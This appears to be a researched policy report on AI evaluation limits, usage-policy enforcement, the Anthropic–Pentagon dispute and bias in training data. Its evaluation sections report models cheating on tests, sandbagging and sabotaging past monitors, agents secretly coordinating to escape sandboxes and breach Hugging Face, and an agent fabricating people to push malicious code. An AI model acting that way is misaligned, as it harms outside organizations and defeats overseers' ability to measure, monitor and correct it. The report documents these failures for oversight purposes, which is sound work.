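A test can also fail to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes people if the model succeeds at it 50% of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

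GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks it exploited flaws in the test environment to find the hidden checks on its work, and in another it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. As a result, METR's measurement depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
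|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to do it properly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for a skill METR wasn't trying to measure.

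METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but an outside check is much weaker when it relies on the developer's own scores. In July 2026, AISI also reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

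### A test that was supposed to last

When a model scores nearly 100% on a test, testers can't tell how much further its abilities go. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that by May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were nearing perfect scores on some of AISI's cyber tests. AISI responded by building harder tests.

It spent five months on a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defenses. Unlike in earlier tests, the designers planted no route for an attacker to find. Each model started without login credentials and had to gain administrative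 control of the company's research systems.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% lower bound on the true success rate is 78%, which would be enough for an attacker who can try again. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

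The result may overstate or understate what the models can do. The network had no human defenders, lacked some protections that real Windows systems use, and was much smaller and tidier than a real company's. An error in its set-up also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or evade a capable security team. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed, and a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

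OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards and requires extra vetting for wider access, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a fair answer about what an ordinary customer can do with the model. It also makes the safety argument depend entirely on the model's safeguards rather than its abilities. The public couldn't assess the safeguards or the abilities before release, because AISI published its findings on December 1, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

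When a test becomes too easy for new models, developers and testers usually replace it. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had mastered them. AISI plans a version of Zero Energy with stronger isolation and two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. But if a test that takes five months' work is already too easy when it is finished, testers will spend long periods without one that is hard enough.

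### Too little time

Pre-release tests have to end before launch, but attackers can work on a released model for as long as it is available. AISI let Claude Mythos Preview use up to 100 million *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model processes, in each attempt on its simulated networks. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so 12 consecutive runs of that length would take about three weeks.

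Testers can save time by running many attempts at once, but somebody then has to read the records, and errors can go unnoticed in the meantime. On September 22, nearly three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its published scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests incorrectly.

Developers answer that assessment continues after launch. OpenAI now monitors all customer use of Astra that involves tools, looking for unauthorized actions by the model. This can catch failures in real use that no tester foresaw. But by then the model is already acting on customers' systems, so monitoring makes up for a short assessment before release only if it stops the harm in time.

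### Models that recognize a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, or worse if it treats the situation as a game in which nobody can get hurt. AISI considered this the main limitation of its supply-chain simulation, since Astra may have picked up signs that the internet wasn't real.

Developers try to find out by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI avoids training its models to make this reasoning look good, because that could teach them to hide their intentions. In June, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably detect something worse. METR added that it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to escape detection.

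Astra came close to that situation within three months. It received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI also found that its chain of thought had become harder to monitor. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI says that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of secret messages in the reasoning. Astra may well be better behaved than its predecessor, but a fall in flags is weaker evidence of improvement when the monitor has become less reliable.

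### When the test causes the harm

In July 2026, an evaluation became an attack on Hugging Face, partly because safeguards were missing and the tasks were very hard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when agents that were supposed to work alone during training began leaving messages for each other in a system that supplied them with software.

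OpenAI had several chances to stop what followed. In late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and some of the messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on June 27 led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the software system as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, before the leaders in charge of the response understood what the messages meant.

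A day later, the agents found another way to communicate and reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of the company's servers, gained access to limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The report attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

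Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until July 19, and it connected that activity to the breach the next day.

The evaluation gave the agents a reason to look for help. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. However, they believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's explanation puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. The scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

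OpenAI argues that its usual protections would have made a large difference. In a later test, the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also says that its current monitoring, which reads chains of thought, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitors for this kind of behavior, so the second claim may overstate how well the monitors work.

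Other testers had similar failures. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system, and the institute stopped all runs within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

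In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to let them download tools, so none of them had to escape from anything. It also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI couldn't establish whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people.

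According to Help Net Security, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during its own cyber evaluations. A configuration error had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

The incidents also cast doubt on the simple statistics of clean runs, which assume that runs are independent. OpenAI's agents pooled what they had learned, and some of AISI's agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. If one run can influence the next, 100 runs give much less information than 100 independent ones. For the same reason, AISI's 10 bad runs out of 122 don't reliably establish a failure rate of 8%.

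### Whose questions do outside testers answer?

Outside testers usually work on terms that the developer sets. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR understood that this review concerned only confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions in response. But because OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on non-public facts, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

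OpenAI later invited two METR employees and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a research organization, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They spent six days at the company over three visits. The first visit was planned to last two days, and OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They had well over a thousand very long records to examine, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

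METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR also needs good relations with companies, and it knew the investigation might discourage others from inviting outsiders in. It acknowledges that these concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

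The published report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, but the company's control over the questions matters more. The investigators could examine how the agents behaved, but Greenblatt lists the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation as outside their remit. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings of May and June.

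As a government body, AISI avoids some of these pressures, but it too needs a developer's cooperation to test a model with its classifiers switched off. After its own incident, AISI asked METR for an outside review. METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An auditor with a legal right of access could also choose its own questions.

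### What testers changed

OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened the isolation of its test systems. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards a model for recognizing a broken task and stopping. It withheld Astra from internal use until the model passed tests of whether it stays within its instructions.

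AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, which used to be the default in this kind of evaluation. It is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, along with checks that every task has a legitimate solution. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off and its supply-chain test of Astra entirely in simulation.

These precautions make testing safer but less realistic. Testers who cut a model off from the internet have to build an imitation of it, and a capable model may notice the difference. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design its supply-chain test. It regards finding failures that no earlier model has shown as an urgent, unsolved problem.

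## Which uses do companies forbid, and how do they enforce the limits?

After releasing a model, a company sets out in a usage policy what customers may not do with it, and uses automated and human checks to stop those who try. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all forbid plainly criminal uses such as fraud, malware and the sexual exploitation of children. They differ more on uses that may be legal but can do serious harm, especially in war, policing and politics.

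### Four policies compared

The table draws on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Anthropic's policy took effect on November 12, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The other two columns come from Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*. The Llama 3 policy covers one family of models, which anyone can download. Meta has no single policy for all its models.

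| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans developing, buying or using them, including conventional ones | Bans developing, making or testing them, and software for targeting or fire control | No clause names weapons; bans content that facilitates violence or illegal activity | Bans military and warfare uses, and work on guns and illegal weapons |
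| Cyberattacks | Bans breaking into or damaging other people's systems | Bans the same, but allows security work that the system's owner has authorized | Bans content that facilitates malware, phishing or disruption of infrastructure | Bans malicious code |
| Surveillance | Bans real-time biometric identification in public spaces and social scoring, among other uses | Bans tracking people without consent, facial recognition and predictive policing | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | Bans espionage, and collecting sensitive personal data without legally required consent |
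| Political manipulation | Bans election interference, and also campaigning and lobbying | Bans deception and voter suppression | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that aim to deceive | Bans disinformation and fake online engagement |
| High-stakes decisions about people | Requires human review | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure; bans criminal-justice decisions | Requires human supervision if the decision could materially harm someone's rights | Bans unlawful discrimination in jobs, credit and housing; no rule on human review |

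A firm that asked for help designing a lawful artillery shell would break the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but could argue that it complied with Google's.

OpenAI has the broadest ban on political uses. It covers campaigning, which *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if the messages are true. Anthropic forbids particular kinds of deception, such as automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin. A campaign that openly used AI to write thousands of honest leaflets could comply with Anthropic's rules but not with OpenAI's. OpenAI's rule is easier to apply, because nobody has to judge whether a leaflet is misleading, but it also prevents honest persuasion.

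Most rules on high-stakes decisions set conditions rather than bans. Under Anthropic's policy, a landlord may use Claude to rank rental applications if a qualified person with the authority to change the ranking reviews it and the applicants learn that AI was involved. Anthropic drops the review requirement for some decisions that wholly favor the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but denying the claim still requires a human reviewer.

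Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude even to suggest whom the police should investigate or what sentence a court should impose. OpenAI forbids using personal traits or profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, but it can approve other police uses.

### Bans that a company can waive

Anthropic calls its prohibitions "universal", but it reserves the right to adapt them by contract to the legal powers and public mission of some government customers. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners and requires prior approval for any national security, intelligence or police use. Google allows exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies that want to use Llama in a prohibited way to send a detailed request.

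Governments may therefore be able to negotiate exceptions to bans that are absolute for ordinary customers. OpenAI's reason is that some prohibited uses benefit society if they have the right safeguards. That is plausible for, say, a defense laboratory that studies malware. But neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's requires the company to publish the exceptions it grants, so outsiders can't tell from the policies which limits apply to the most powerful customers.

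### From refusal to a ban

Cyberattacks are a good test of enforcement because a thief and an engineer doing her job may ask a model, in the same words, to find a way into a company's server. Anthropic permits such requests if the user owns the system, has the owner's authorization, or is taking part in a program that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, but the model usually can't verify any of this.

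The first layer of enforcement is refusal training. In a reply to the human rights organization Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) distinguished its restrictions on customers from "model-level safeguards", which are meant to stop the model from facilitating serious harm. The behavior a model is trained to avoid can differ from what customers are forbidden to do. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding customers to generate rude text. Refusal training sometimes fails, as it did for about one request in twelve in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests of Astra.

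Companies also use classifiers, which can block an exchange as it happens or flag it for later. Google combines automated systems with human review, according to the enforcement page of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Human reviewers can consider an account's history, which matters when someone splits an attack into harmless-looking parts. Requests to map a network, get around a login page and write a ransom note look much worse together than separately. Anthropic forbids customers to spread such work over several accounts.

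If the company confirms a violation, it can choose from several penalties. Anthropic may warn the customer, slow down or limit access, or suspend or close the account. Google notifies the user and may restrict the whole Google account after repeated violations, which is a heavy penalty for anyone who uses that account for email. Google and OpenAI both let users appeal. Anthropic forbids banned customers from returning under a new account, but it can enforce that rule only if it recognizes them.

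OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports on misuse they have found and stopped. Other companies can use these reports to look for the same methods, since a hacker who loses access to one model can try another. However, a threat report covers only the misuse the company detected, so a short one may mean that there was little misuse or that the company missed most of it.

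OpenAI used to do more checking in advance. According to its changelog, until October 2022 developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications, and in November of that year it stopped requiring them to register and relied on monitoring instead. The change made it easier to serve many customers, but OpenAI then had to look for rare misuse among an enormous number of legitimate requests.

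### A hundred false alarms for each true one

As an invented example, suppose that one request in 100,000 is misuse, and that a detector catches 99% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests. Out of ten million requests, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 cases of misuse, but it would also flag about 10,000 legitimate requests, or about 100 false alarms for each true one.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flagged request really is misuse:

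(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

The detector is accurate and wrongly flags only a tiny share of legitimate requests, but misuse is so rare that these false alarms still far outnumber the correct ones. This *base-rate problem* shrinks quickly as misuse becomes more common among the requests the detector examines.

| Share of requests that are misuse | False alarms for each true one |
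|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 |
| 1 in 100 | about 0.1 |

If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flag, the 10,000 or so flags would take about 840 hours, a day's work for 105 people. The company could run the flagged requests through a second detector. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 10 false flags would remain alongside 98 correct ones. In practice, both detectors would probably wrongly flag the same requests, because malware analysts send many that look malicious to any detector.

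Looking at whole accounts helps for the same reason and fails in the same way. An ordinary customer who sends 1,000 requests would get about one false flag on average, so ten flags would be suspicious. But the malware analyst might get ten flags in a normal morning's work.

A sensible company therefore matches its response to the strength of the evidence, because a mistaken ban could shut down a customer's business, while a mistaken block only causes some delay. Anthropic tells customers that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and Google reserves account restrictions for repeated violations. However, this caution means a real attacker may get several more attempts before losing access.

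### Who may use the advanced cyber functions?

Companies can also reduce false alarms by finding out who is asking. Anthropic blocks some cyber requests by default, including some that its policy allows. Customers who do legitimate security work can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which adjusts the safeguards for those who meet its criteria. Anthropic runs a similar program for the life sciences.

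In 2026 both leading developers sold some models at two levels of permission. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved customers and offered the more restricted Fable 5.1 to everyone else. OpenAI limited access to the most advanced cyber features of GPT-6.2 Astra and required extra vetting for wider access to the model.

This arrangement also improves detection among the remaining customers. If security professionals caused half of the false alarms in the example, moving them all to a verified program would leave about 50 false alarms for each true one instead of 100. The company could also tighten the public version's safeguards without cutting off the people who repair software.

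An identity check can't establish what a customer will do after approval. A verified employee may later commit a crime, or a thief may steal a verified account. The company still has to monitor approved customers, who could do more damage through misuse because they face weaker safeguards. The criteria may also exclude independent researchers or small organizations, who would lose a tool for defending their systems, while a well-funded attacker may find another model.

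Resellers could undermine the checks by passing on requests from people the developer has never vetted. OpenAI therefore requires services to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, and Anthropic forbids unauthorized resale. Checks on customers who rent computing power raise different problems, because those customers may be building their own models.

OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and any attempt to get around its safeguards. This gives the company grounds to ban attackers who claim to be researchers. But an outsider who wants to test whether the restrictions on cyber functions work must either get OpenAI's permission or break its rules.

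### Looser limits on military use

OpenAI banned military and warfare uses by name until January 2024, when it removed those words but kept a ban on weapons development. Its changelog describes the update only as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service. Since November 2026, the policy has included a procedure for approving military, intelligence and police customers, so OpenAI now decides case by case whether to allow military uses.

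OpenAI gives its reasons for the change in a statement of principles for such partnerships. It argues that AI can help democracies defend their people and institutions, and cites changes in the technology, its safeguards and the threats countries face. It still rules out support for mass domestic surveillance and requires human judgment in high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force.

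Google moved in the same direction in 2025, when it removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives also argued that democracies should lead in AI. This argument has some force, since a country whose best developers refuse all military work may have to defend itself with weaker systems. But while it is a reason to work with democratic governments, it isn't a reason for a company to give up every specific limit on how they use its AI.

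OpenAI kept some specific limits when it agreed to supply models for classified work at the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In its statement on the agreement, OpenAI named three "red lines":

- mass domestic surveillance
- directing autonomous weapons systems
- high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It criticized other developers for weakening their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies.

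Critics doubt that the limits will hold under existing laws and policies, according to *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, an article on the technology news site Built In. The disagreement is partly about definitions. A ban on mass domestic surveillance may prevent little if the government can legally buy data about millions of people and argue that analyzing it isn't surveillance. OpenAI's technical safeguards could help in such a case, but only if the company can see enough of the classified work to notice the problem.

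### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The two later clashed over the terms, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

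In February 2026, Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to drop these limits, as the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* recounts. In March the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation let the government bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Defense Department.

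The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, defended the designation on CNBC on November 20. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that because the department's suppliers develop weapons, a tool they can't use for that purpose is a supply chain risk.

Michael's complaint covers a wider range of military work than the two limits Anthropic defended in the negotiations. Anthropic's published policy forbids weapons development and names battlefield management as a prohibited form of tracking. But the policy also lets Anthropic relax its rules in government contracts, so the published text doesn't show what the department could have obtained. The department kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC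 report that Freedom Bunker cites, so the limits evidently left room for a good deal of military work.

The government had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The law firm analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains why the results differed. In August, a federal judge in California found that one designation was invalid under the statute and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

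On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that the law required a finding of malice, that the government had other reasonable options, and that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process. The majority rejected all of these arguments.

Much of the majority's reasoning concerned Anthropic's control over its own model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government customers, once it was deployed. The majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates. It also cited times when the model had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

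This reasoning could apply to any developer that trains and updates a model, because they all have similar influence over their models, and refusal training is one of the main ways to enforce a usage policy. The department has a fair point that a military shouldn't discover mid-operation that a supplier's software will refuse a task, but it could avoid that risk by choosing another supplier, without barring its contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for it.

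On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law written for hostile foreign actors so far that it could apply to any government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, while the request was pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

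Unless Anthropic wins, the designation puts contractors that use its models at risk of contract violations and disrupted services. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that figure.

### When anyone can download the model

A company can enforce its usage policy this closely only while it controls access to the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers, and the company can't recall the copies. It can't see or scan these users' requests, and they have no accounts for it to close. Users can also leave out the classifiers, and with some further training they can remove much of the model's tendency to refuse.

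A license can still forbid particular uses, as Meta's does for Llama 3. To enforce the terms, Meta would have to learn of a violation, identify the user and go to court. Its policy gives an email address for reporting violations. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a large company with a reputation to protect, but it has little effect on an anonymous criminal.

On August 10, 2026, Meta dropped even these terms for a new model, Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion parameters, can run on a laptop, and was released under the Apache 2.0 license, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source license with no list of forbidden uses, so a person who uses Muse Glimmer to write malware may break the law but doesn't violate a Meta usage policy. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change as an improvement on the "janky"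 Llama licenses.

Customers who reach Meta's models through its own servers face different terms. A copy from August 2026, held by ConductAtlas, requires them to follow an acceptable use policy and lets Meta keep their content to detect violations. Meta can therefore monitor some customers closely and know nothing about others, depending on how they obtained the model.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay in favor of American open models on the day of the release. He argued that US restrictions help foreign developers (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Hugging Face notes that people can run the model privately and at lower cost. These are real benefits, and a model small enough for a laptop is less likely to be dangerous than one like Astra.

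The developer of a more capable downloadable model would have to rely mainly on the assessment before release. Testers would need to examine the model without its safeguards, since users could remove them. A company that hosts a downloadable model for others can apply its own usage policy, but a customer it bans can download the weights.

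## Can changing the training data reduce a model's bias?

Changing the training data can reduce a model's bias if the developer knows which imbalance it wants to remove and can measure it. In 2022, OpenAI reversed most of an imbalance between men and women that its filters had created. Developers have shown much less progress toward broader goals, such as the fair treatment of job applicants, because later training also shapes the result and people disagree about what it should be. The pledges of 2022 and 2023 mention bias but don't specify how to measure it, so each company can choose its own method.

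Changing the training data has an advantage over a usage policy because it affects every copy of the model, including those that people download and run on their own computers.

### How bias gets into the data

Developers usually train a language model in two broad stages, and bias can enter at either one. During *pretraining*, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. During *post-training*, the developer uses example answers and feedback to turn the model into an assistant.

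Web text over-represents some places and people. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which contains English pages from a 2019 snapshot of the web. They traced the servers of 175,000 pages and found 51.3% in the United States. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population, hosted 3.4% as many pages as the US, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many. Server location is a rough guide to where a page comes from, since an Indian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, but pages hosted abroad probably don't explain a gap that large.

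The text also reflects its writers' attitudes. In paragraphs that mentioned Jewish people, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in C4 were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned Arabs. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4, showed a bias in the same direction when it had to guess, for example, which of two women was a bad driver. Dodge and colleagues described this only as a correlation. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change the text, retrain the model and compare the answers.

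Labels add the judgments of the people who write them. Developers train classifiers on labeled examples, then use them to filter the model's training data. If the labelers mistake a dialect for abuse, the classifier can repeat their mistake across millions of documents. During post-training, raters who prefer one style of answer can make the model more likely to produce it.

A picture that appears a hundred times in the training data influences a model far more than one that appears once. OpenAI found this when its early image generators reproduced some training images exactly. Nearly all of these were simple graphics, and all had close duplicates in the data. The company removed duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, and then found no reproduced training images in a test with 50,000 prompts.

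Newer models are also trained on synthetic data, such as text generated by other models, which could pass an older model's biases on to its successor. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.1 partly on synthetic data from other models.

### When a filter creates the bias

The best-documented examples of biased filters are old, but developers still filter their data and rarely publish comparable figures. In 2022, OpenAI described how it filtered the training data for DALL-E 2, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions. The company trained classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set them to catch nearly all such images, even if that meant removing many harmless ones. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't break OpenAI's rules.

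OpenAI tested the effect of its filters by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more images of men than of women, and the filtered version generated almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

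OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same two explanations.

If "woman" and "man" had been equally common at the start, these cuts would have lowered the share of "woman" from 50% to about 48%. That drop is small compared with the disappearance of nearly all the female chief executives. The filters may have removed more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. Either way, an average over the whole dataset can fail to show a change that users would notice.

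C4 had a cruder filter, a blocklist that discarded every page containing a "bad" word. The list came from a project that kept such words out of a search engine's suggestions, and included ordinary words such as "sex". The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, perhaps because a long page is more likely to contain a forbidden word.

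Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to guess the dialect of each document. The blocklist had removed 6.2% of the documents classed as White-aligned English, 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English and 42% of those classed as African American English. Many of the removed documents were harmless. In a sample of 100,000, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

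The blocklist worsened an existing shortage of African American English. After filtering, the dialect accounted for 0.07% of C4's documents. If the blocklist removed 42% of the documents in the dialect, their share beforehand was still only about 0.11%. Most of the shortage must therefore come from the web pages available, C4's other filters, or errors by the dialect model, which was trained on tweets. Dropping the blocklist, as Dodge and colleagues advised, would have been sensible but would have left the corpus very unbalanced.

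### Restoring the balance

Suppose a dataset contains 50 images of women and 50 of men, and a filter removes 20% of the women's images and 5% of the men's. On average, 40 images of women and 47.5 of men remain. The share of women has fallen from 50% to

40 ÷ (40 + 47.5) ≈ 46%

To reverse this, the developer gives each remaining image a weight equal to 1 divided by the share of its group that survived:

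- women: 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25, and 40 × 1.25 = 50
- men: 1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.053, and 47.5 × 1.053 ≈ 50

During training, the weight multiplies the *loss*, which measures the model's error on an example. An error on an image of a woman now counts 1.25 times as much, as if the dataset contained some of those images twice.

This *reweighting* is easy when somebody has labeled each image and knows how many the filter removed. OpenAI automated it with a classifier that estimated the probability that an image came from the full dataset rather than the filtered one. An image with a probability of 80% got a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, because the filtered data contained too few images like it.

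OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak. A very powerful classifier could learn the filter's exact rule, and every surviving image would then get the same weight, leaving the bias uncorrected. A weaker one detects only broad features, such as the presence of a woman, and raises the weight of similar images. After reweighting, OpenAI's caption count showed changes of about 1% in opposite directions, compared with the earlier reductions of 14% and 6%.

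That is a good result, but OpenAI was only trying to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one, which already drew too few female chief executives. The company described the bias in the original data as a difficult problem that it was still studying.

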